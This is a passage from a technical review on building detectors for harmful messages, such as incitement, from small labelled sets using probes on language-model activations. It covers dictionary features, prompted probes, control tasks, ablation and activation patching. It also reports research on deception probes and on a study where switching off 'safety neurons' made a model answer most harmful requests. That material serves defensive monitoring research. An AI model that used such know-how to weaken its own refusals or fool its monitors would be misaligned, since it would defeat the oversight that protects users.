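Pooling accounts for part of the apparent advantage of dictionary features in earlier work. Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage on one dataset, using each unit's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, dictionary probes with maximum pooling beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for last-token dictionary probes. The share fell to 8.7% when attention-pooled baselines were added to the comparison. Taking each neuron's maximum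 separately, as the Anthropic baseline did, worked poorly.

Dictionary features helped expose faults in the data. In a task that asked whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, one feature that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. In another task, a feature for ungrammatical text revealed that many sentences were mislabelled. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. A classifier that uses a ready-made feature has few weights to fit, so it is less likely to fit the labelling errors.

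Plain probes can reveal the same problems. The logistic regression for the ChatGPT task, when run over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. A team with ten positive examples can easily repeat this check because it needs no more labels. If the highest-scoring messages have nothing to do with the class, the probe has learned something other than the class.

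Other studies disagree about the value of dictionary features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that dictionary probes outperformed probes on the original activations in most of the monitoring tasks they studied at OpenAI. Goodfire reports the same for a detector of personal information built for the Japanese company Rakuten. Dictionary probes generalised better from synthetic training data to real data, and did better with noisy labels and non-English text. This is a company's account of its own product on one task, but many teams with few labels also have to train on synthetic text and apply the detector to real text. Kantamneni and colleagues give stronger evidence about the average case because they tested 113 tasks. However, they did not test ten positives together with thousands of negatives,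 and they measured AUC, which can be high even when a detector produces a damaging number of false positives. For a team with ten positives, their results are a reason not to train an autoencoder just to build a detector, but if a dictionary already exists for the model, trying it takes little effort.

### When the true features are known

There is no list of the concepts a real network represents, so when a dictionary probe fails, it is hard to tell whether the autoencoder missed the concept or the network doesn't represent it as a direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features with known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features fire together, and some can fire only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

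They trained several types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, on 200 million samples and matched each learned feature to the closest true one. The best type averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the activations to recognise the 4,096 most common true features averaged 0.974. Since every true feature was a direction in the activations, the weakness must lie in the autoencoders and how they learn. Autoencoders that activated more features per sample had higher recall but lower precision.

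The logistic regressions in the comparison had far more labels than most safety teams have. They used two million labelled samples, 80% of them for training, so even a feature at the benchmark's minimum rate of 0.05% would have about 800 positive training examples. The regressions also had a threshold tuned for each feature, whereas a dictionary feature counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. If a team has only ten positives, a ready-made feature with an F1 of 0.88 could easily beat a newly trained probe, provided the team can identify the right feature. The benchmark shows how much better a probe can become with more labels.

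### A few positives and many negatives

Harmless examples are plentiful, so a team with ten positives must choose between training on ten negatives and training on thousands. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared the two options on email spam, with 1,750 negatives, and on dishonest answers from a language model, with 340. They trained a range of probes on one to ten positives and repeated each experiment with ten random splits of the data.

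| Task | Positives | Change in AUC from extra negatives | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

These averages cover only the five probe types with the highest AUCs, so a team that has to choose one type in advance may gain less.

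The size of the benefit fits the earlier formula, in which the variance of a difference of class means is proportional to $1/n_++1/n_-$. With five positives and five negatives, this sum is 0.4. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. Starting from equal classes, adding negatives can therefore reduce the variance by at most as much as doubling both classes would. With 100 positives, the variance is already small, so halving it changes little.

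When negatives far outnumber positives, the examples usually need to be weighted, or the negatives dominate the error that training minimises. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave each class the same total weight by setting $c_i=n/(2n_+)$ for positives and $n/(2n_-)$ for negatives, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives and $n$ is their sum. With ten positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has a weight of 88 and each negative about 0.5. They found that this worked better than sampling the classes at different rates.

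The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to new kinds of data. On spam text messages, they raised the email probes' AUC by 0.012 with one to ten positives but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. A plausible reason is that a probe trained on extra ordinary emails learns in detail how spam differs from those particular emails. Negatives should therefore come from the traffic the detector will run on.

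Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write additional spam emails from the one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. The best factor is uncertain, because the main text reports twofold expansion as best for the five leading probes, while a figure caption gives threefold as best on average over all 13 types. Expanding to 10 or 20 times the real number usually reduced performance, especially with very few real examples. They suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, and some of the emails they inspected were very similar to each other. Dictionary probes, however, kept improving even at the highest factors.

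For a team with 10 positives, this suggests adding 10 or 20 synthetic ones, reading each one, and using thousands of real negatives. But the evidence comes from favourable conditions. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The test sets were also half positive, so the results don't measure the probes' precision on real traffic, where positives are rare.

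Probes on larger models may need fewer positive examples. In the same spam task, probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to do better with one to ten positives, although some smaller models beat larger ones.

### Asking the model to classify the text first

To build a prompted probe, a team adds a description of the monitoring task to the text, which changes what the model represents, and trains a linear probe on the resulting activations. Tillman and Mossing found that this combination beat both an ordinary probe and asking the model for its verdict. They describe it as highly data-efficient and recommend it when a team can spare the extra computation. Asking the model directly needs no training examples and was a reasonable baseline, but probes could substantially outperform it given enough training data. A team with ten positive examples should therefore try asking the model first, which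 leaves all ten for testing.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, examined which part of the added instruction matters. They placed a short suffix after the user's message and trained probes to recognise harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a model. One suffix told the model to begin by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B, a third told the model to read the message carefully, and a fourth stated an unrelated fact about the ocean. They used 13 datasets and three open models, and always tested each probe on a dataset it had not been trained on.

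| Suffix, on Llama-3.1-8B | Change in AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| Read carefully | −0.4 points | 22% |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 points | 22% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 points | 51% |

The meaningless labels improved the AUC almost as much as the real ones but reduced recall at a strict threshold, a difference that comparing suffixes by AUC alone would miss. On Gemma-4-12B, recall at the strict threshold was also about seven points higher with meaningful labels than with A and B. On Qwen3.5-9B, suffixes made little difference, probably because its AUC was already high. David and Fomin caution that recall at a single strict threshold varies a lot, so the exact gains are uncertain.

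In Gemma, the difference-of-means directions for different sources of malicious text were nearly at right angles without a suffix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification suffix raised this to 0.90. A direction computed from all sources but one then separated the remaining source from harmless text with an AUC of about 0.93, compared with 0.74 without the suffix. The other two models already had similar directions without a suffix. Ten positives rarely cover every form of a class, so anything that makes the forms look alike inside the model could help a detector trained on those ten recognise the forms they miss. David and Fomin trained on thousands of examples, so the benefit with ten positives is a conjecture.

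The suffix adds little computation in their design because it is 29 tokens long and the system reuses the computation it has already done on the user's message. The system reads the probe at the end of the suffix, then discards the suffix before writing the answer.

### Combining several layers

All the probes so far read one layer, but different layers may carry different evidence. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector called SIREN that draws on every layer of a language model:

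1. They average each layer's activations over the tokens and train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the result.
2. Within each layer, they rank neurons by the absolute size of their weights, divided by the layer's total. They keep the smallest set whose shares add up to a chosen threshold, between 0.6 and 0.9, and call these "safety neurons".
3. They give each layer a weight $\alpha_l$ according to the F1 score $f_l$ of its regression on validation data:

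$$\alpha_l=\frac{f_l-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}$$

4. They multiply the selected activations by these weights, join them into one list and train a small neural network on it.

On seven public safety benchmarks, SIREN reached an average F1 of 86.7% with Qwen3-4B as its base, compared with 83.4% for Qwen3Guard-4B, a safety classifier built from the same model. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same benchmarks, so some of this lead may come from fitting each benchmark's labelling rules. SIREN also outperformed the existing classifiers on a benchmark of model reasoning that was not used in its training. Combining layers improved F1 considerably, as the best single layer of Qwen3-4B, in the middle of the network, reached only about 79%.

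SIREN was trained on 236,528 labelled examples, and its method would be unreliable with ten positives. If a team holds out two of them to weight the layers, chance largely determines the weights. If 32 layers each had a recall of 80% and no false positives, about 20 would have an F1 of 1 on the two held-out positives, ten would have 0.67, and one or two would have 0. The formula would then give equally good layers very different weights. Equal weights are safer, and they lowered the average F1 by only about 1.3 points in Jiao and colleagues' tests. Selecting neurons matters even less for accuracy. On Llama-3.2-1B, using 4,214 of 32,706 neurons gave 85.8%, and using all of them gave 85.7%.

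Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of a paper that *Science* published in 2026, reduce each layer to one or a few directions, which they call concept vectors. They train a nonlinear predictor $f$ on a layer's activations and find out which changes in the activations affect its predictions most. For this they compute

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

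where $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the direction in which the prediction for example $i$ rises fastest. The main direction of $M$ is the concept vector. They then retrain the predictor with more emphasis on the directions that $M$ picks out, and repeat. A final predictor combines the scores from all layers.

The method reportedly needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, but its detection tests used far more, including 12,051 training examples for one hallucination benchmark and 550 for another. On the larger benchmark, its F1 was 0.939, compared with 0.934 for logistic regressions combined in the same way. The gap was wider when the directions learned on that benchmark were applied to a more general hallucination task, with scores of 0.720 and 0.638. On the benchmark with 550 training examples, combining layers gave 0.628 and the best single layer 0.674, a difference within the random error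 of a 50-example test. With 20 examples and 4,000 neurons, $M$ would have 16 million entries estimated from only 20 gradients, so a difference of means in one middle layer is a more sensible first attempt.

Prompt pairs can supply more examples for such a direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) computes concept vectors by comparing prompts with and without an added prefix, using the difference of means, logistic regression and three other methods. Because the prefix supplies the contrast, a team can make hundreds of pairs without finding new positives. Beaglehole and colleagues' method also accepts unpaired labelled prompts, whereas some older methods work only with pairs. The direction may detect the prefix, or the model's response to it, rather than harmful content in a user's own words. A team using prompt pairs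 can keep all ten real positives for testing, which would expose this failure if it is severe.

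## Testing whether the network uses the unit for the concept

A unit can predict a class even if it doesn't affect how the network handles that class. The network may hold the information without using it, or the unit may respond to something that often appears alongside the class. More labels from the same sources won't reveal either problem. Researchers have to test the unit on different data, compare it with baselines that contain no learned concept, or change its activation and see whether the network's output changes.

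### Why a predictive unit may play no part

Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, high for messages that incite violence and low for all others, but only the first affects later layers. Both have the same AUC, so no amount of labelled data could distinguish them. A researcher could do so by changing each neuron's activation separately, because the output depends only on the first.

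Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish the information neurons encode from the information the network uses. Earlier studies had mostly ranked neurons by how well a probe could predict a property from the top few. That approach measures only what the neurons encode, and it doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. In some of their tests, one type of probe did better with a deliberately bad ranking than another did with its own.

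A unit can also track something correlated with the class. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect when a language model is lying. In one check, the inserted replies made no claims, so they could not differ in honesty. The probes still distinguished between the instructions the model had received.

The table shows four invented units in a model that refuses to help write inciting posts. All four have an AUC of 0.9 in the original sample.

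| What the unit responds to | AUC on a new source | AUC against near-misses | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formatting of one forum | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | None |
| Violent vocabulary | High | About 0.5 | Fewer refusals |
| Incitement, but later layers ignore it | High | High | None |
| Incitement, and later layers use it | High | High | Fewer refusals |

Causal tests can't replace the other tests. If the model refuses partly because a request contains violent words, ablating the vocabulary unit will reduce refusals, even though that unit doesn't represent incitement.

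### New sources and near-misses

The easiest test uses labelled examples from a source that wasn't used to choose the unit. The team keeps the unit, the threshold and the way of combining tokens fixed, then measures recall and the false positive rate again. Good results show that the link doesn't depend on the original source.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests deception probes this way, training them on simple statements and evaluating them on ten datasets of more realistic deception. One result still involves some selection, because the probe with the best average was chosen using 50 examples from each of three of those datasets. Another uses the highest-scoring probe on each dataset, which gives an upper limit rather than an estimate of what a team could achieve. In a strict test, researchers would choose the probe before looking at any of the new datasets.

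A unit can pass because the new source has the same bias as the old one. If a team collected examples from both forums by searching for "kill", a unit that responds to "kill" will do well on both. Failure is also ambiguous, because the new source may contain forms of the class that were missing from the original sample.

Near-miss negatives test whether a unit responds to more than the topic, but only against the near-misses included in the test, and these may be easier to separate from the threats than they look. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares its probes with a classifier given only the words. If word counts separate the threats from the near-misses as well as the unit does, the team needs harder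 near-misses.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe may succeed because it has enough weights to memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task that has random answers. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

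$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They trained several probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

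The larger neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy provides less evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

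Shuffling the labels of separate messages is a weaker test. *The Model's Tell* (2026) does this with probes that detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. With shuffled labels, the probes' AUC on test data fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is good evidence against memorisation or a leak between the training and test data. The paper concludes that the probes capture features of leakage, but the AUC of a probe that had learned only the source of each message would also have fallen to about 0.50, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the source along with every other link.

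For harmful content, a better control is to give each forum, author or template one random label and apply it to all of that group's messages. The team trains the probe on some messages and tests it on others from the same groups. If the probe reaches an AUC of 0.85 on the random labels, it can distinguish the groups, so an AUC of 0.92 on the real labels may mostly reflect which groups contain more threats. With only four forums, the team can try all 14 assignments that use both labels.

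*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether copying a stored activation into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in a chain of reasoning, so one control assigns a random label to each position in the chain, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had learned more than position.

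Critics dispute what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting method got 74.5% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe compared, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone learns random labels, without help from the model's activations.

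An alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the probe predicts each label after training on the previous ones:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{examples } 1,\dots,i-1)$$

Encoding 20 balanced labels by guessing takes 20 bits. If a probe guesses the first four and then gives each correct label a probability of 90%, the total is only about 6.4 bits. A probe that needs many examples before it improves has a higher total, so a low total indicates that the information is easy to learn from a small sample. It can't distinguish the class from a confound that is equally easy to learn.

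### The same method on an untrained network

Another baseline is an untrained network, since a match that also appears there doesn't depend on training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, revised in January 2026, applied this test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in several versions:

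- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input)
- a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared

They trained autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested the descriptions. In the main test, a judge model was given a description and passages with certain tokens marked, and had to pick out the passages where those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

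Features in random networks can probably also get high description scores because a simple description, such as "fires on the word Tuesday", is easy to verify even there. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as would be expected if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random networks, those features mostly responded to one token or a few. The researchers claim only that a high average description score doesn't show that autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing.

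A feature accurately described as "violent threats" may do little more than detect particular words. If it outperforms features from an untrained network, that is evidence that training contributed something, but later layers may still not use it.

In a related test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. One version fixed the features' directions, another kept them close to their random starting points, and a third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

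| Test | Fully trained autoencoders | Autoencoders with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to what the model outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising, because it measures the effect of changing features. A feature can therefore pass a causal test even if the autoencoder has not found the concepts the network uses. The synthetic test also suggests that autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare classes. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

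### Ablation

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a unit. Besides setting the unit to zero or to its average, the team can give it the activation it had on another, randomly chosen input. If $y$ is the probability that a model refuses a request and $y_{-u}$ is that probability after ablating unit $u$, a useful measure is

$$\underset{\text{positives}}{\text{mean}}(y-y_{-u})\;-\;\underset{\text{near-misses}}{\text{mean}}(y-y_{-u})$$

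The subtraction is needed because a unit that supports all refusals or the model's grammar would affect both groups. The team should also check ordinary text. The hate-speech experiment with NEAT did not include this check.

A small sample also limits what ablation can show. Suppose ablating a unit turns a refusal into an answer for five of ten prompts and never does the reverse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way with probability $2\times(1/2)^5$, or 6%. For six changes, the probability would be 3%. After searching many units, the team should also confirm the chosen one on new prompts. Ablating random units with similar activation provides a baseline for how much any change of that size disturbs the output.

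### Backup units and abnormal activations

An ablation can have no visible effect because another unit takes over. Suppose an earlier layer computes a threat signal $s$, which is 4 for a threat and 0 otherwise. A main unit copies it, and a later backup unit supplies whatever is missing:

$$m=s,\qquad b=\max(0,\,s-m),\qquad \text{refusal score}=m+b$$

For a threat, the main unit's value $m$ is 4, the backup's value $b$ is 0 and the score is 4. Ablating the main unit raises the backup to 4, so the score doesn't change. Ablating only the backup doesn't change the score either. The score drops to 0 if the team ablates both units, or if it ablates the main unit while holding the backup at its original value of 0. The second method measures the main unit's direct contribution, even though the backup would normally compensate for its loss.

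A single ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the network ignores a unit. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether changing neurons in multilingual BERT altered properties of the words it predicted, such as tense or gender. In most settings, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors. In some settings, ablating the neurons a ranking placed last produced more of the expected changes than ablating those it placed first.

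The opposite mistake occurs when an ablation gives the network activations it would not normally encounter. If a neuron's activation averages 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, setting it to zero puts it 12 standard deviations below average. Later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. When Antverg and Belinkov ablated 600–700 neurons, the model mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. Setting neurons to their average activations instead helps, but doing this to many neurons at once can still create a combination that no real input produces.

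### Raising the activation

Researchers can also raise a unit's activation, which they often call steering. For a direction $d$, they add a multiple of it to the layer's activations:

$$x'=x+\alpha d$$

If increasing $\alpha$ makes the model more likely to treat a harmless request as incitement, while an equally large step in a random direction does not, the direction can influence that behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, because a large enough step may activate parts of the network that real inputs leave inactive.

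Antverg and Belinkov compared this approach with ablation by shifting neurons towards the average activations of another class, such as from masculine to feminine. They counted how often the model changed the word, and how often it changed only the intended property and kept the same base word. These are the results for 50 neurons in one layer, for grammatical gender in Spanish:

| Change to the 50 neurons | All errors | Same base word, different gender |
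|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1% | 0% |
| Shift towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

Ablation alone would have suggested that these neurons did not matter. The results show that the model can respond to these neurons, but are weaker evidence about how it handles normal text, because the shift moved the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between the two class averages.

The experiment also tested whether the best neurons for prediction were the best for changing the output. For prediction with small sets of neurons, the best ranking came from a probe that assumed normally distributed activations. For changing the output, ranking by difference of means was usually best. When the experiment edited singular and plural in Spanish at layer 12, using the top 80 neurons by difference of means changed only the intended property in 40% of predictions, compared with 16% using the top 140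 from the probe's ranking. A team that wants to both detect a concept and edit the output may need different units for each task.

### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Activation swapping, also called activation patching, uses values that the network itself produced. The team runs both messages of a matched pair, such as a call to violence and a court report that quotes it. It then copies the unit's activation from the call into the run on the report and lets the later layers continue. If the unit is a direction $w$ of length 1, the change is

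$$x'_{\text{report}}=x_{\text{report}}+\left(w\cdot x_{\text{call}}-w\cdot x_{\text{report}}\right)w$$

which leaves everything at right angles to $w$ unchanged. The effect is easiest to interpret as a share of the original difference in output:

$$\frac{y_{\text{swapped}}-y_{\text{report}}}{y_{\text{call}}-y_{\text{report}}}$$

If the model refuses the call with probability 0.9 and the report with probability 0.1, and the swap raises the refusal probability for the report to 0.5, the unit accounts for half of the difference. The team should also swap in the other direction. In the backup example, copying the harmless activation into the run on the threat has no effect because the backup compensates, but copying the threat activation into the harmless run raises the refusal score from 0 to 4.

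This is the strongest of these tests because it links a realistic change in the unit to the distinction that defines the class. It can still mislead if the pairs all differ in the same irrelevant way, for example if every report contains legal language. When messages differ in length, the researcher must also decide which tokens correspond. An activation that is normal on its own may be unusual in combination with the rest of the other message's activations.

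### Toxicity in single neurons and whole layers

In *Redefining Experts* (NeurIPS 2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues compared single neurons with whole layers as detectors of toxic comments. They used Jigsaw, a set of English Wikipedia comments, and ToxiCN, a set of Chinese social media posts. For each neuron, they took the highest activation over each comment's tokens and calculated the AUC. For each layer, they used k-means to divide the comments into two clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the labels.

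| Average AUC over four models | Single neurons | Whole layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.547 | 0.633 |
| ToxiCN | 0.569 | 0.610 |

The paper reports the gain on Jigsaw as 15.84 percentage points, but 15.84% is the relative increase, and the absolute difference is 8.7 points. Neither result is good enough for a detector. With a yes-or-no output, an AUC of 0.633 corresponds to, for example, 63% recall and a 37% false positive rate. If 0.1% of inputs were harmful, about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

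The comparison is also weak evidence about the best neurons, which a team would choose over an average one. Between 3.7% and 9.5% of neurons, depending on the model, had an AUC above 0.55 on Jigsaw. Most had an AUC below 0.5, possibly because the toxic comments were shorter and the maximum over tokens tends to be higher for longer texts. The result does support the narrower point that an AUC slightly above 0.5, which earlier work used to identify "expert" neurons, is far too weak a criterion.

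Shaik and colleagues also argue that researchers have confused units that detect toxicity in a text with units that make a model write toxic text. Suppressing the first kind could damage the model's understanding without addressing the cause of its output. Their own method, EigenShift, changes only the final matrix $W$, which converts the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. They decompose it as

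$$W=U\Sigma V^\top$$

where each column $v_i$ of $V$ is a direction and the matching value in $\Sigma$ is its strength. They find the directions with the largest average difference between activations that precede toxic tokens and those that precede others, then reduce the strength of those directions.

The next table gives the results for LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower values are better.

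| Change | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 6.2 |
| Set expert neurons to zero | 0% | 43,517 |
| Reduce expert neurons according to their AUC | 3.6% | 19.3 |
| EigenShift | 4.7% | 9.8 |

Setting the neurons to zero eliminated toxicity because the model no longer wrote coherent text. If toxicity had been the only measure, this method would have seemed the most successful.

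EigenShift did much less damage, but it was not very selective. The result in the table comes from removing 1,024 directions, about a quarter of the total. Removing 410 left 9.2% of outputs toxic, while weakening five directions by 10% left 9.3%. Since such a small change had almost the same effect, part of the reduction may be variation between runs. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the edited model can still recognise toxic text, so these figures don't establish that detection and generation are separate.

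### What tuning safety neurons shows

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, presented at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, looked for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. They treated each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. For each harmful request $x$, they measured how much removing neuron $u$ changed the layer's output $h$, and kept the neurons that exceeded a threshold $\epsilon$ on every request:

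$$\lVert h_{-u}(x)-h(x)\rVert_2\ge\epsilon\quad\text{for every harmful } x$$

They then switched off these "safety neurons", about 0.5% of the total, and compared the result with switching off the same number of random ones. For Llama3-8B-Instruction, the results were:

| Neurons switched off | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 70.6% |
| Random | 21.9% | 68.4% |
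| Safety neurons | 82.8% | 67.6% |

The loss of refusals is good evidence that the model's refusals depend on the selected neurons. Accuracy on general tasks fell only slightly, so the loss was not just a result of general damage to the model.

However, the selection used only harmful requests, so it would also have picked up neurons that matter for every request. When Zhao and colleagues later applied the same method to Wikipedia text, some of the safety neurons overlapped with neurons important for general language. Random neurons are a fairly weak baseline because most of them probably have little effect on anything. A better comparison would be neurons selected with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

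In a second experiment, they trained only the safety neurons on 50 examples of the model refusing a harmful request. For Llama3-8B-Instruction, the harmful score, which is the average success rate of four kinds of attack, fell from 65.5 to 2.0, and general accuracy did not fall. So changing a small set of weights with very few examples is enough to make the model refuse far more often. This result does not show that the model's concept of harm is located in those neurons, because training other weights might have worked just as well. The main comparison was with another training method, not with tuning random neurons.

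*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) shows why that missing comparison matters. Researchers had identified 16 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that seemed to control truthfulness. A simple edit worked much better on those heads than on 16 random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best possible edit for each set, editing the random heads often worked just as well. A successful edit at the chosen heads was therefore no evidence that truthfulness was located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly notes that such experiments alone don't show whether a component is necessary for the change or the best place to make it.

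The tuning experiment also doesn't show that the safety neurons would work as a detector, because it doesn't measure how often they activate on harmless requests or whether their activations separate harmful requests from near-misses. The general tasks were mostly school-style questions and mathematics, which are a weak test of whether the tuned model wrongly refuses harmless questions about weapons or crime. A low harmful score can also come from a broken model. When Zhao and colleagues trained a different model for ten rounds instead of one, both its harmful score and its general accuracy fell to zero.

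### When a team needs causal evidence

A detector needs only to predict reliably, so a team can build one from a unit that the network does not use. If the team required causal evidence, it could discard a good detector, because backup units can hide the effect of intervening on a unit, and the best units for prediction may differ from the best ones for intervention.

There are still two arguments for preferring units that the network uses. Further training is less likely to preserve information that the network doesn't use, so a detector based on that information might stop working after an update. An attacker who suppresses a unit the network uses may also make the model worse at the harmful task. Both arguments are plausible, but neither guarantees a reliable detector. The team can test them by measuring the detector's performance again after updates and attacks.

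A claim about the network's reasoning, such as that a model refused because it recognised incitement, needs evidence that changing the unit changes the refusal and that the unit responds to incitement rather than violent words. A team that edits the unit needs different causal evidence. It has to show that the edit changes the intended behaviour on new inputs without changing how the model handles near-misses and ordinary text. It doesn't have to prove that the model stores the concept in that unit, but if it claims that the location matters, it also has to show that the edit works better than the same amount of editing elsewhere.

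## How safety teams build and run detectors from small labelled sets

A detector that does well on a test set must also work on live traffic, where almost every message is harmless and people keep changing what they write. Suppose a team wants a probe for messages that incite violence on a chat service and has 40 real examples. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations have described how they handled most of the steps this team would face, though they usually had far more examples.

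### Writing the definition and collecting the first examples

The team starts with a written definition, because everyone who labels or generates examples has to apply the same rule. In the 2025 Anthropic paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They worked from a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and restricted content. The constitution also restricts attempts to teach the model a new cipher, presumably because a cipher can hide a dangerous request. A definition of incitement might need a similar rule for coded language.

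The team then needs near-misses as well as positives. For Google's cyberattack probes, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled both. Kramár and colleagues describe near-misses such as questions about how the 2017 Equifax data breach worked, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from people on security training courses. They also generated conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious, along with similar ones that stay harmless. Without the harmless conversations, a probe might learn to fire on any long discussion of security.

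### Generating more examples

Forty positives rarely cover all the ways people phrase a threat, so the team can ask a language model for more. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes this way. They wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied too heavily on certain words, so they broke the task into steps:

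1. GPT-4o invented a wide range of high-stakes and low-stakes situations.
2. For each situation, it wrote messages in different tones, lengths, languages and styles.
3. It rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
4. They also removed messages that a simple word-count classifier could identify from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

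They trained probes on the activations of one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, five of them human-written. The mean AUC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They removed ambiguous conversations from the test data too, which makes the test easier than live traffic in one respect. A team working on incitement that did the same would lose many of the near-misses it most needs.

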